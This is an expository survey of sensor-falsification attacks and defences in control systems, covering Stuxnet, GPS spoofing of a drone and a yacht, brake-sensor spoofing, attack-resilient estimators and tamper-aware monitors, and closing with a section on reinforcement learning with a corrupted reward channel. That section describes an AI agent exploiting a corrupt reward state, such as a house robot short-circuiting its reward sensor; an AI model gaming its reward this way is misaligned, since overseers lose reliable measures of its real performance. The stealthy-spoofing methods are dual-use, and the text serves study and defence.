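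In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach* (2017), the defender adds state variables that depend on the original plant and whose behaviour changes over time. For example, the defender could build a circuit with variable resistors or capacitors and change their values at random. This defence requires a plant that can be fitted with such a part. According to the paper, the longer a setting stays in place, the more easily the attacker can work it out.

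*A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2019) analyses this approach and two others. One varies the control system's own parameters, similar to the vent example, whereas the extra part lets the plant work as before. The other adds sensors with a nonlinear response, which make it harder for an attacker to learn the changing settings from the readings.

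All these approaches work only if the attacker doesn't know the settings while they are in use. An attacker who got them from the defender's computer could still run the covert attack.

### Sensors the attacker cannot reach

The defender can also secure a few sensors by guarding them physically or authenticating their messages, although authentication does not protect against a false magnetic field or radio signal.

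If the defender knows which sensors are safe, the plant only has to remain observable after the loss of any 2s of the others. The proof is the same as for the 2s theorem, except that two explanations of the readings can now disagree only about the sensors not known to be safe. If the safe sensors alone determine the state, any number of the others can be false. The car with two position receivers and a wheel-speed sensor tolerates no false sensors, but if one receiver is safe, the estimator can ignore the other two sensors. Making only the wheel-speed sensor safe does not help, because the attacker can still shift one of the position readings.

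*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) combines secure sensors with a test signal. It assumes a linear model, noise within known bounds, and a known set of secure sensors. The attacker knows the model, the control rule and the alarm threshold, but simulates the plant without the test signal.

At each step, the monitor uses the secure sensors to compute the set of states the plant could be in. For each suspicious sensor, it computes the set of readings these states allow. If the actual reading lies outside this set, the sensor is under attack. The test signal is a series of small changes to the input. The program chooses these changes to move the plant's true readings as far as possible from the ones the attacker would predict.

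Tian and colleagues simulated a drone with a satellite navigation receiver, a LiDAR (a laser sensor that here gives position), an inertial sensor that gives velocity, and a barometer that gives height. The attacker falsified the satellite and LiDAR readings, and the drone left its course without setting off chi-squared tests with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. During the test signal, the monitor exposed the weaker of two attacks after 1.7 seconds for the satellite receiver and 4.6 seconds for the LiDAR, and the stronger attack after 0.7 and 1.4 seconds. The test signal could change the drone's acceleration by up to 2 metres per second squared in each direction, a noticeable disturbance.

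This result depends on how the attacker behaves. The inertial sensor and the barometer together do not determine horizontal position, so an attacker could slowly shift the live satellite and LiDAR readings sideways by the same amount. The shifted readings would still contain the response to the test signal, so the monitor could detect the attack only once the shift exceeded its uncertainty about the position. That uncertainty grows with time because the monitor must estimate horizontal position by adding up velocities.

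The list of secure sensors is another weak point. Tian and colleagues base it on the detector's outputs and prior knowledge of the system. But the detector does not flag a stealthy attack, so most of the evidence for trusting a sensor would have to come from prior knowledge.

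## How have attacks and defences fared on real vehicles and plants?

Most of the guarantees assume that an attacker controls only some of the sensors. That assumption has failed on real machines, usually because many sensors depended on one device or signal.

### Natanz: every reading through one controller

The early version of Stuxnet ran on the controllers that protected the centrifuges at Natanz from damage. The centrifuges stood in groups of 164, called cascades, and one controller served up to six cascades. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, found that the malware was designed for 3 to 30 pressure sensors per cascade, which measured the gas at each stage. One infected controller could therefore falsify as many as 180 of these sensors at once, making the number of attacked sensors, s, equal to the total number, p.

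Each stage also had its own small pressure controller, which opened an exhaust valve if the pressure rose too high and could have served as an independent check. But these controllers had a data link to the infected one. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malware used the link to change their calibration so that they registered every pressure as normal. The sensors at the inlet and outlets of each cascade would also have raised an alarm, but they were the same product with the same logic, so the same method worked on them.

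Replayed sensor readings look plausible only while the plant would be expected to behave as it did during the recording. Stuxnet's designers seem to have understood this. According to McDonald and colleagues, the malware waited for the plant to reach a steady state, which could take about 30 days, before recording. Even a secret test signal might not have exposed the replay, because the malware ran on the controller that would have sent the signal.

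The version that followed in 2009 attacked the speed of the centrifuge rotors instead. Langner stresses that it did not replay recorded data, although most accounts say it did. Communications of the ACM, for example, describes a single worm that exploited several previously unknown Windows flaws and also replayed recorded data. McDonald and colleagues found that the early version, which did replay data, exploited no Windows flaws.

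The later version stopped the legitimate control program while it changed the speeds. Any display of rotor speed would have taken its values from the controller's memory, which the stopped program no longer updated, so it would have frozen at the last normal values. This would have looked right because rotor speed normally stays constant. The malware drove the rotors from their usual 63,000 revolutions per minute up to 84,600 for 15 minutes, and a month later down to 120 and back up again. It could not hide the change in sound, and Langner points out that staff in the hall could have heard it if they had taken off their ear protection.

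How much either version achieved is uncertain. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than the usual rate of breakage would explain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, consider Stuxnet a possible cause. By then the attackers had switched to manipulating rotor speeds. McDonald and colleagues call the early version's success unclear, and take the change of strategy as a sign that it did not fully meet its makers' goals. Stuxnet, the most famous replay attack, is therefore good evidence that such attacks can be built, but there is only weak evidence that its replay version did much damage.

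### Brake sensors: one device for each false reading

The standard model lets the attacker add any value to a captured sensor's reading. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, in *Noninvasive Spoofing Attacks For Anti-lock Braking Systems*, tested whether someone could do this to a wheel-speed sensor without opening it or touching its wiring. On a laboratory bench, an electric motor turned a toothed ring in front of two sensors from a Mazda. One sensor gave the true speed, and a small electromagnetic device acted on the other.

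A crude form of the attack changed the sensor's reading, but the researchers could not control the new value because the real magnetic field still reached the sensor. A more refined form made the reading follow their chosen speed almost exactly. The assumption therefore holds for this kind of sensor, at least in bench tests. The experiment involved no moving vehicle, and the car that skidded off an icy road was in an industrial simulator.

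A car has one such sensor at each wheel, so an attacker needs a device at every wheel to falsify all four. In that respect the sensors are far more independent than those at Natanz. But one sensor's reading cannot be used to check another's, because on ice each wheel may turn at a different speed. In the simulation the false reading was zero, so the system released the brake on a wheel that was still turning.

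A model of the wheel could help here. A heavy wheel cannot stop instantly, so a sudden drop to zero would leave a large residual. But an attacker who lowered the reading at a believable rate would leave a much smaller one.

### A drone that descended because it seemed to rise

In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin sent false satellite-navigation signals to a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The US Department of Homeland Security had offered researchers the chance to run such tests. According to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), the drone cost $80,000 and combined readings from an altimeter, a magnetometer, an inertial unit and a civil GPS receiver in an extended Kalman filter, a Kalman filter for nonlinear plants.

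*Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, describes an attack in which a transmitter half a mile away sent false signals to a drone hovering 50 feet above the ground. The signals made the drone appear to drift upwards, so the autopilot descended to compensate, and a safety pilot took over just before it would have hit the ground.

The altimeter readings should have disagreed with the false climb in the GPS data, and a decoder with both height sensors could at least have detected the mismatch. A Kalman filter instead blends the readings, giving GPS a large weight if the designer expects it to be accurate. The experiment therefore tested the filter more than the set of sensors.

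Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) adds that the drone had a mode for flying without GPS, which was off because the test called for a drone that relied on GPS. The result shows that carrying different kinds of sensors gives no protection by itself, but not how the drone would have fared with that mode on.

### A yacht and an imaginary current

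A year later the team tried the same kind of attack on a ship. The test took place about 30 miles off Italy aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht travelling from Monaco to Rhodes (UT News, *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea*, 2013). GPS Daily reports that one briefcase-sized transmitter overpowered the genuine signals at both of the yacht's GPS antennas. According to Inside GNSS, the yacht ended up on a parallel course hundreds of metres from the intended one. Humphreys said that everyone on board could feel the ship turn, while the chart display showed a straight line.

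Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, explain why such an attack is hard to notice: it can look like an ocean current. Let q be the ship's sideways distance from its route, v the sideways speed at which it steers through the water, and c the sideways speed of the current, which changes slowly. With one-second steps,

q(t+1) = q(t) + v(t) + c

The compass and the speed log (a sensor that measures speed through the water) together give v. Neither responds to the current c, because it carries the water and the ship along together. Only the satellite receivers show the current's effect.

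If an attacker makes the reported position drift by an extra d metres every second, the readings exactly match those of a ship in a current of c + d, so the attack is undetectable. The autopilot steers against the imaginary current, so the ship leaves its route in the opposite direction at d metres per second while the display still shows it on course.

In practice the crew knows roughly how strong the currents are, which limits d. If they can rule out only errors of more than 0.25 metres per second in their estimate of the current, a false drift just below that speed takes the ship 500 metres off course in about 33 minutes. Halving the uncertainty would double that time.

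### How long unlike sensors stay independent

Navigators can estimate a position without satellites by *dead reckoning*, which means starting from the last known position and adding up course and speed. The estimate is independent of satellite signals only until someone resets it with a new position fix, which on most ships comes from a satellite receiver. Bhatti and Humphreys note that navigators working on paper charts reset it at least once an hour, and as often as every three minutes in difficult waters. If the receiver is being spoofed, each reset makes the false position the starting point for the next check.

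Resetting less often is one remedy, but it lets dead-reckoning errors grow. In 1995 the cable to the GPS antenna of the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* came loose shortly after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The navigation unit switched to dead reckoning, and nobody on the bridge noticed. The ship was 31 kilometres off course when it ran aground near Nantucket.

Bhatti and Humphreys therefore optimise how often their detector compares the satellite position with dead reckoning. They choose the interval that minimises the probability of the ship exceeding its safety limit before an alarm, which is similar to rating a detector by the damage it allows. They conclude that even the best combination of compass, speed log and a model of the ship could not reliably catch a subtle attack before the error became dangerous.

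Radar does better, since it measures the distance to real coastlines and buoys. Bhatti and Humphreys put its range at about 20 kilometres at most, so the yacht's radar could not have seen the Italian coast from 30 miles out. Closer to land, the radar picture often fails to match the chart even on a normal day, because tides move the shoreline and many charts are coarse. They say that many crews don't compare the two or wouldn't trust the comparison. A detection threshold wide enough to allow for the ordinary mismatch would also let some spoofed errors through.

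The grounding of the *Royal Majesty* also shows that evidence from a different kind of source does not help if people discount it. The crew misidentified one buoy, ignored the absence of another, and still trusted the display when a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. Spare satellite receivers later became standard on ships. A spare helps if a cable comes loose, but a false signal gives both receivers the wrong position.

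### Counting causes instead of sensors

The yacht's two receivers count as two sensors in the bound s < p/2, although a single transmitter falsified both. This is *common-mode corruption*, in which one cause falsifies several sensors at once. It may also affect other instruments on a modern ship. Ships broadcast their positions by radio to avoid collisions, but those positions usually come from satellite receivers. The increasingly popular *satellite compass* also takes its heading from satellite signals. A gyrocompass is nearly independent of them, because false positions tens of kilometres out would turn it by only about a degree.

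The theorem still holds if we treat all the sensors that a single attack can falsify as one group. When the attacker can corrupt at most k groups, a decoder can recover the state if and only if the plant stays observable after the loss of any 2k groups. The proof is the same as before, with groups in place of sensors.

Under this count, the car with three position receivers, which tolerated one false sensor, may tolerate none. If all three are satellite receivers, they form a single group, and one transmitter can shift them all by the same amount without the car being able to detect it. If one uses satellites, another uses roadside beacons and the third matches radar echoes to a map, they form three groups, and the car tolerates the loss of any one.

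Deciding what belongs in a group is the hard part. The stage pressure controllers at Natanz look like a separate group until one considers the data link. Bhatti and Humphreys treat radar and sonar as trustworthy, but concede that a fuller analysis would have to consider a single attacker who falsifies the radar, sonar and satellite signals so that they agree with one another.

### Checking the signal itself

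Spoofing from a single transmitter is cheap, but the false signals all come from one direction, whereas genuine satellite signals reach a ship from many parts of the sky. A receiver that measures direction can therefore detect the attack. IEEE Spectrum's *How to Detect a GPS Spoof on a Superyacht* presents a live demonstration of a detector that works this way and alerts the people on board. Sail-World reports that Mark Psiaki and Brady O'Hanlon of Cornell University spent a week on the *White Rose of Drachs* the year after the first test, testing their detector against Humphreys's transmitter. This check needs no model of the ship and no estimate of the current, so an attacker can't evade it by making the false position drift slowly, but it assumes that the false signals share a direction.

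Authentication is the other approach. Galileo, the European satellite system, has offered signed navigation data since July 2025, and a receiver that supports the service can reject data without a valid signature. The signature protects the data but not the signal's timing, which the receiver uses to work out its position. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with their signatures intact, so the timing still needs a separate check.

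Bhatti and Humphreys knew of no confirmed malicious case when they wrote, but spoofing has since become routine at sea. In 2026 Lloyd's List Intelligence, a shipping-data company, found signs of satellite spoofing most often in the Black Sea, the Sea of Azov, the Red Sea near Sudan, and around Russian ports on the Baltic and the Arctic Ocean. It also said spoofing had become harder to detect over the past year.

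The evidence comes from the positions that ships broadcast, but some ships broadcast false positions on purpose to hide where they are. A false track may therefore come from a deceived crew or a dishonest one, and the broadcast alone may not be enough to tell which.

### Resilient estimation on a ground robot

The attacks above faced ordinary filters or no monitor at all. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania put an estimator designed to withstand sensor attacks on a LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle. In *Design and Implementation of Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pajic, Bezzo and colleagues describe a cruise control that must hold a constant speed while an attacker falsifies readings from some of the vehicle's sensors. They built on the decoder of Fawzi and colleagues, using a seventh-order model of a skid-steered vehicle.

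The main obstacle was the model, because the decoder of Fawzi and colleagues needs the exact matrices. Pajic, Weimer and colleagues (2014) reject this assumption as unrealistic in *Robustness of attack-resilient state estimators*. Some of the model's error comes from the vehicle and some from the computer that runs the estimator. If a speed reading arrives 20 milliseconds late while the vehicle accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, it is wrong by 0.02 metres per second, even though the sensor works perfectly and nobody has attacked it. Unsynchronised sensors cause the same kind of error.

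As with noise, the estimator has to accept small mismatches, and Pajic and colleagues bound the resulting error in the state estimate. Computing the bound is slow because it requires going through the possible sets of attacked sensors, but engineers need to do it only once, when they design the system. Pajic and colleagues checked the method in 1,000 simulation runs on 100 random plants with ten state variables and five sensors.

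An engineer who knows how large an error the vehicle can tolerate can also use the bound to work out how precisely the computer has to keep time.

For the LandShark, the robustness analysis links a 0.5 per cent error in the wheel encoders to 0.1 metres per second. The group then tested a version for an ordinary American car, first in simulation and then in the car. These tests support the claim that the decoder can run on real hardware with an imperfect model. They provide less evidence about an attacker who studies the model and picks the worst set of sensors, although the bound is meant to cover that case.

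Pajic and colleagues list attacks on the controller itself, like the one at Natanz, as a separate class, and rely on other techniques to keep malicious code out.

Even when the estimator works, slack in the model limits the accuracy it can guarantee. How much this matters depends on the estimate's use. A speed error of 0.1 metres per second is acceptable for cruise control, but if the error stays constant, a vehicle that calculates its position by adding up its speed over time will be 6 metres off after a minute and 360 metres off after an hour.

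## What can a task specification that reads only sensor records establish?

People often estimate a system's state to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle reached its destination or a tank ever overflowed. Engineers write the question as a *task specification*, and a program checks it against the record of a run. The program has only the sensor readings, so an attacker who falsifies them may get it to accept a run that failed.

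### Formulas and reward machines

*Temporal logic* adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Two common ones are F, for "at some step", and G, for "at every step". The task "eventually reach the goal and never enter the danger zone" then becomes

F goal ∧ G ¬danger

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". *Signal temporal logic* does the same for measured quantities, with conditions such as x ≥ 10. *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) defines offline monitoring as checking whether a complete recorded trace satisfies such a formula.

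Many monitors also compute a *robustness* value, whose sign gives the verdict and whose size gives the margin. In the most common version, which *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) also uses, "at some step" becomes a maximum over time, while "at every step" and "and" become minimums. Suppose a car must reach position 10 and never pass position 30, in metres. If it drives from 0 to 5, it misses the goal by 5 metres and stays 25 metres short of the danger zone. The robustness is the smaller of −5 and 25, so the car has failed by 5 metres.

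In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from numerical rewards. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, propose writing the reward as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as events occur and gives out rewards. For the car, the states could be "under way", "reached" and "failed". The event "goal" moves the machine from "under way" to "reached", and the event "danger" moves it from either of those states to "failed". The machine gives a reward of 1 if it is in "reached" when the drive ends. Reward machines can express loops, sequences and conditions, which makes them as expressive as regular languages, the patterns that a finite automaton can recognise.

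A separate *labelling function* determines which events count as having occurred. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) defines it as a function of the environment's states and the agent's actions, so its labels are correct by definition. In practice, a program has to infer the labels from sensor readings. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes them as the events that the agent detects. If the label "goal" comes from a GPS receiver, anyone who can shift the GPS reading can make the reward machine issue a reward.

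### Why a more expressive language does not help

Suppose a real success and a tampered failure produce the same observation trace y. A specification that depends only on the trace is a function V that assigns a verdict to each trace. It returns V(y) in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

The proof assumes only that V has no input besides the record y. V could be a temporal formula, a reward machine, a program with unlimited memory or an expert reading the log. Randomizing the verdict does not help. A judge who accepts y with probability q rejects the real success with probability 1 − q and accepts the failure with probability q, so the two error probabilities add up to 1.

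Suppose a car has one position receiver and a wheel-speed sensor, and its task is "position eventually reaches 10". The car drives from 0 to 5 while an attacker adds 10 to every position reading. The receiver shows 10 to 15, and the wheel-speed sensor shows the true speed. A car that drove from 10 to 15 without an attack would produce the same readings. The robustness computed from the readings is +5, but the true value is −5.

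Adding "and nobody tampered with the receiver" to the formula changes nothing, because a program would have to check this condition using the same readings. A seal that reports when someone opens the receiver could help, because it adds a reading that may differ between the two runs. It would not help against a false radio signal, which doesn't require opening the receiver.

Other attacks produce a trace that no normal run could. If the attacker starts the shift halfway through the drive, the recorded position jumps by about 10 metres in one second while the wheel-speed sensor shows 1 metre per second. A formula that requires only position 10 accepts this trace too. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* points out that several reward machines can agree on every sequence of labels that the environment permits and still differ on other sequences. So two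 machines that are equally correct in normal operation may give different rewards on a tampered trace, and a designer can choose one that withholds the reward when the trace is impossible. This works only against detectable attacks, not covert ones.

### Decoding before judging

If at most s sensors are false and the plant is 2s-sparse observable, a decoder can recover the state at every step. Evaluating any formula about the run so far on these states, instead of on the raw readings, then gives the right verdict. The sensors therefore limit what a specification can establish, and the choice of specification language matters only for expressing the task.

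With identical sensors, the decoding can be built into the formula. For a car with three position receivers, at most one of them false, a suitable formula is "at some step, at least two receivers show 10 or more". If the car reaches 10, at least two receivers show it, and if it doesn't, at most one can show 10 or more. Requiring only one receiver to show 10 or more would let an attacker fake a success, and requiring all three would let the attacker hide a real one.

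With noisy sensors, the decoded states are only approximately right. If every decoded position is within ε of the true one, the decoded robustness is within ε of its true value, because changing each number in a list by at most ε changes the list's maximum and minimum by at most ε. The verdict is certain when the decoded robustness is more than ε from zero. If the decoded run passes by 0.3 metres and ε is 0.5, the car may have stopped up to 0.2 metres short.

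### When a verdict needs less than the full state

Sensor records can establish whether a run met the specification even when they don't determine the state. They do so exactly when all the runs that could have produced the readings, with at most s false sensors, satisfy the specification, or all of them violate it. The true run is one of these, so it must have the same result. Otherwise, the readings fit both a success and a failure, and the impossibility proof applies.

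The car with two position receivers and a wheel-speed sensor cannot tolerate even one false sensor, because a constant offset on one receiver leaves two possible positions. Suppose the GPS receiver always shows 10 metres more than the beacon receiver, the wheel-speed sensor fits both, and at most one sensor is false. At the end of the drive, the verdicts depend on how far the car went:

| Highest GPS position | Highest beacon position | Did the car reach 10? | Did it stay at or below 30? |
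|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −1 | No | Yes |
| 15 | 5 | Unknown | Yes |
| 22 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| 35 | 25 | Yes | Unknown |

Nobody can tell which receiver is false in any of these rows, yet six of the eight verdicts are certain.

An engineer can also check in advance whether a specification is safe from every attack on s sensors. It is safe if and only if, whenever two runs have the same inputs but only one satisfies the specification, their readings differ on at least 2s + 1 sensors. The proof is the same as for the 2s theorem, restricted to such pairs of runs.

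For the car, two runs with different speeds differ on all three sensors. The task "never drive faster than 15 metres a second" is therefore safe from an attack on any one sensor, but "reach position 10" is not. A specification can also be easier to satisfy than to check. For example, a timetable that requires the car to be at position 10 after a minute may be easy for the driver to meet but impossible to verify with these sensors.

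### Verdicts while the run continues

Until a run ends, a monitor has only part of the record. If the car has not yet reached position 10, it may still do so. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, therefore uses three verdicts. A monitor returns "true" if the property holds on all executions consistent with what it has observed, "false" if the property fails on all of them, and "?" otherwise. The definition covers missing information about the past as well as the future, so it also fits a monitor that must allow for false sensor readings, provided the executions considered include those with possible attacks.

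Bollig's fault examples show how much timing can matter. In each system, the observer normally sees the symbol p at every step and cannot see the fault itself.

- In one system, a warning symbol r appears two steps after any fault. The observer always learns of the fault, with a fixed delay.
- In another, p continues forever whether or not a fault has occurred, and the observer never learns of it.
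- In a third, r always appears after a fault, but the delay can be arbitrarily long.

If we treat tampering as the fault, then in the system with unlimited delay, evidence of tampering is certain to arrive, but it may arrive after a reward given at a fixed time.

Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, study channels that disturb the record on its way to the monitor. Their logic, EDMon, has operators for losing, repeating or replacing an event and for swapping two neighbouring events. It can express which properties these disturbances leave unaffected and which properties one can reliably monitor over a given channel.

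What a specification can establish from sensor records depends on the property and the disturbance. If the channel can only lose events and the monitor receives "danger", the car was in the danger zone. If no "danger" arrives, the event may have been lost, so the monitor cannot confirm that the car stayed out. If the channel only swaps the order of events, the monitor can still determine whether the car ever entered the danger zone, but it may not be able to determine whether the car reached the goal first. Repeated events affect only the checking of properties that depend on counting or timing.

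If the channel can replace any number of events, it can turn any record into any other of the same length. A monitor can then confirm only properties that hold for every possible record, such as "the car either reaches the goal or does not". This corresponds to the case in which an attacker controls every sensor. Ferguson and colleagues write about noise, but a verdict that holds under every possible disturbance also holds under one that an attacker picks. Their four operators do not include the 2s theorem's assumption that some sensors stay clean throughout, since replacing an event replaces everything reported at that step.

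A monitor can also predict possible failures. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) describes a program that checks at each step whether any undetected attack on the sensors could bring the plant into an unsafe state within the next T steps. If so, the operators get an early warning. Otherwise, they need not act during that time, even if an intruder is present. The check starts from the current state estimate, so it can wrongly indicate safety if an attack has already shifted that estimate.

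### Supervisors that act on event logs

Many systems are easier to describe by events, such as "door opened" or "user logged in", than by continuous quantities. Control theorists call them *discrete-event systems* and model them as finite automata. A *supervisor* receives a log of events and decides which events to allow next. It can block some events, such as granting access, but not others, such as an intrusion. Its task is to allow exactly the event sequences in a desired set K.

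Wakaiki, Tabuada and Hespanha (2017), in *Supervisory Control of Discrete-event Systems under Attacks*, apply the ideas of secure state estimation to discrete-event systems. The supervisor does not know which of several possible attackers it faces, and each can alter the log in its own way.

They prove that a supervisor can enforce K against all of these attackers if and only if two conditions hold. First, events that the supervisor cannot block must never lead out of K. Second, if an event is allowed after one sequence in K and forbidden after another, possible attackers must not be able to make the two sequences look the same. The supervisor therefore needs only enough information about the state to make the right decision, just as a monitor needs only enough to reach the right verdict.

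When attackers can insert or delete particular types of log entry, a simple test is to take every pair of possible attackers, remove all the entry types that either could insert or delete, and check whether the remaining log is enough to enforce K without an attacker. The test removes the entries of two attackers, even though only one is ever present, for the same reason that the 2s theorem removes 2s sensors.

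Their example is a computer system in which an intruder must carry out M exploits to steal the credentials for a secure service. A separate security system logs each exploit. The supervisor must grant access to a user who has carried out no exploits, and must refuse access and remove the user's authorisation once the user has carried out all M. If the user has carried out only some of them, either decision is safe. The intruder may control one of the M logs and can insert false entries in it or delete true ones.

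An honest user then has entries in at most one log, and an intruder who has carried out all M exploits has entries in at least M − 1. The supervisor can tell them apart if and only if M is at least 3. With M = 2, a single entry for exploit 1 could be a false entry for an honest user, or a true one left by an intruder who carried out both exploits and deleted the entry for exploit 2.

With three or more logs, the supervisor grants access until entries appear in two different logs. After a single entry, it can't determine whether the user has carried out zero, one or two exploits, but it doesn't need to. If the intruder may control s logs, the same calculation gives a minimum of 2s + 1 logs. As with the sensors at Natanz, the logs must actually be separate, because an intruder who can edit a server that stores all of them controls every log.

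The test takes time polynomial in the number of states of the system, but building the supervisor can take exponential time. Wakaiki and colleagues build one supervisor for each pair of attackers and combine them, so the exponent depends only on the number of states in the original system. One could also make a copy of the system for each possible attacker, treat the attacker's identity as a hidden first event, and use standard methods on the enlarged model, but the exponent would then depend on the number of states in all the copies. With 20 states and 10 attackers, the enlarged model would have 200 states.

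If the conditions fail, no supervisor can guarantee success against an attacker who knows its rule. Wakaiki and colleagues conjecture that the best supervisor would then choose at random and succeed with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

#### Finding the attacks first

Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis of Sensor Deception Attacks at the Supervisory Layer of Cyber-Physical Systems*, design attacks so that engineers can find weak points before a real attacker does. Their attacker knows the system and the supervisor, sees every event the supervisor would see, and can insert or delete some types of event. The attacker tries to bring the system into an unsafe state that it never reaches in normal operation. The attack is stealthy if the supervisor receives only sequences that could occur in normal operation, since any other sequence raises an alarm.

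For example, suppose a tank starts full, and the supervisor allows the pump to add one bucket of water each time someone draws one out. An attacker inserts a false "drawn" event. The supervisor follows its rule and allows the pump to run, which makes the tank overflow. The log contains "drawn, filled", as it would after a normal run, so a program that uses the log to check that the tank never overflows accepts the run.

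Their algorithm builds a graph of everything the attacker and the system could do. Each point in the graph combines the states the system could be in with the state the supervisor believes it is in. The search stops exploring a branch when the supervisor would notice the attack, or when the attacker can be sure the system is unsafe. They call an attack strong if the attacker can be sure of having succeeded at some point, and weak if success is only possible.

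Timing also matters for attacks that need several false events in a row. Meira-Góes and colleagues consider an attacker who can always finish before the system does anything else, one who can make only a limited number of changes before the system acts, and one whom the system can interrupt at any point. An attack that works for the fastest attacker may fail for one whom the system can interrupt, because a real event may arrive when only part of the false sequence is in the log.

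*Supervisor Synthesis to Thwart Cyber Attack with Bounded Sensor Reading Alterations* (2016) designs supervisors that withstand attackers who can alter readings freely, as long as each altered sequence stays within a fixed length. *Modeling and Control of Discrete Event Systems under Joint Sensor-Actuator Cyber Attacks* (2022) comes closer to decoding before judging, because it computes the set of states that fit the possibly falsified log and bases the supervisor's decisions on that set. It also looks for the supervisor that blocks as little as possible while keeping the system safe, since an attacker could easily stop the plant if the supervisor blocked every controllable event whenever the log was in doubt.

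## Do the same bounds hold for an AI agent's reward channel?

The reward an AI agent receives in training is also a measurement that may be false, whether it comes from a program, a sensor or a person. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies when an agent can still learn what its designers want. Its bound has the same factor of two as the sensor theorem, but it only helps an agent built to seek the true reward.

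### Rewards that are false in some states

Their model, the corrupt reward MDP, extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step the agent is in some state x, chooses an action and moves to a new state. Each state has a *true reward* R(x) between 0 and 1, which expresses what the designers want. The agent receives the *observed reward*

R̂(x) = C(x, R(x))

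where C is the *corruption function*. In most states it returns the true reward unchanged, and in a corrupt state it returns something else. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In that state C returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

The measure of performance is *regret*, which is how much less true reward a policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns on average than the best policy for the same environment. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret across all the environments the agent might be in.

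If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function becomes C(x, 1 − r). The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at every step, so a higher reward in one means an equally lower reward in the other.

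Suppose the robot can only stand in the shower or bake cakes, and it observes a reward of 1 for the shower and 0 for cakes. The true rewards are either the same as these or swapped. Compared with the best policy, a robot that spends a fraction f of its time in the shower loses 1 − f per step in the first case and f in the second. The larger of these losses is at least ½, and the largest possible loss is 1. The sensor theorem similarly uses two different states that produce identical readings.

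Any further result requires a limit on the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers know some states to be safe, such as those in the laboratory that built the robot, and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They reject a limit on the size of the error, because a corrupt state can have the maximum observed reward and a true reward of zero. The number q therefore plays the same role as s, the number of false sensors.

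This limit is not enough by itself. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward. Two corrupt states can make it do almost as badly as possible, even if high rewards are common and the agent can reach any state and stay there. With ten states, it can lose 0.9 in reward per step. After exploring, it settles in the state that looks best, but the same observations also fit an environment in which that state has the lowest true reward and another has the highest.

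The problem is that ordinary reinforcement learning lacks redundancy. The agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so each reward has a single sensor, just as each of the five cups of tea has one thermometer.

An agent can limit the damage by being less greedy. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Under the same favourable conditions, its average regret per step is at most

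1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

where N is the number of states. If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, that is about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues also tested this in a grid world with 25 squares, one of which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With four good squares worth 0.9 each, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, averaged a true reward of about 0.01 after a million steps, while a quantilising agent averaged 0.74. With one good square, the quantilising agent averaged only 0.38, so the method needs good options to outnumber corrupt ones.

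### Learning about a state from elsewhere

With decoupled feedback, an agent in one state can receive a report on another state. For example, a robot in the kitchen can ask someone whether it should stand in the shower. The report may be false if the agent's current state is corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time, provided that for each state x′ either

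- the agent can receive a report on x′ in at least one safe state, or
- it can receive reports on x′ in more than 2q states.

A report made in a safe state is true by assumption. Without one, the agent takes a majority vote, which gives the right answer because at most q of the reports are false, at least q + 1 are true, and all the true ones agree. The agent moves at random until it has collected all the reports. The time limit in the proof is generous, at about 330 billion steps for 25 states, four actions and an average trip of at most five steps between any two states.

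The sensor theorem gives the same condition. The list of all true rewards can be treated as the constant state of a plant. Each state of the agent is then a sensor that measures some of the rewards. Leaving safe states aside, this plant stays observable after the loss of any 2q sensors if and only if more than 2q sensors measure each reward.

The other half of the sensor proof also carries over. Suppose the agent can receive reports on x′ in only 2q states, none of them safe. If half the reports give a reward of 0 and half give 1, either half could be false, so the agent cannot learn which is. Everitt and colleagues prove only that their condition is sufficient. They mention that a slightly weaker condition would be enough if the agent first identified the corrupt states and ignored them. This helps when a corrupt state also produces other false reports that reports from other states contradict,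 but not when its only false report is the one on x′.

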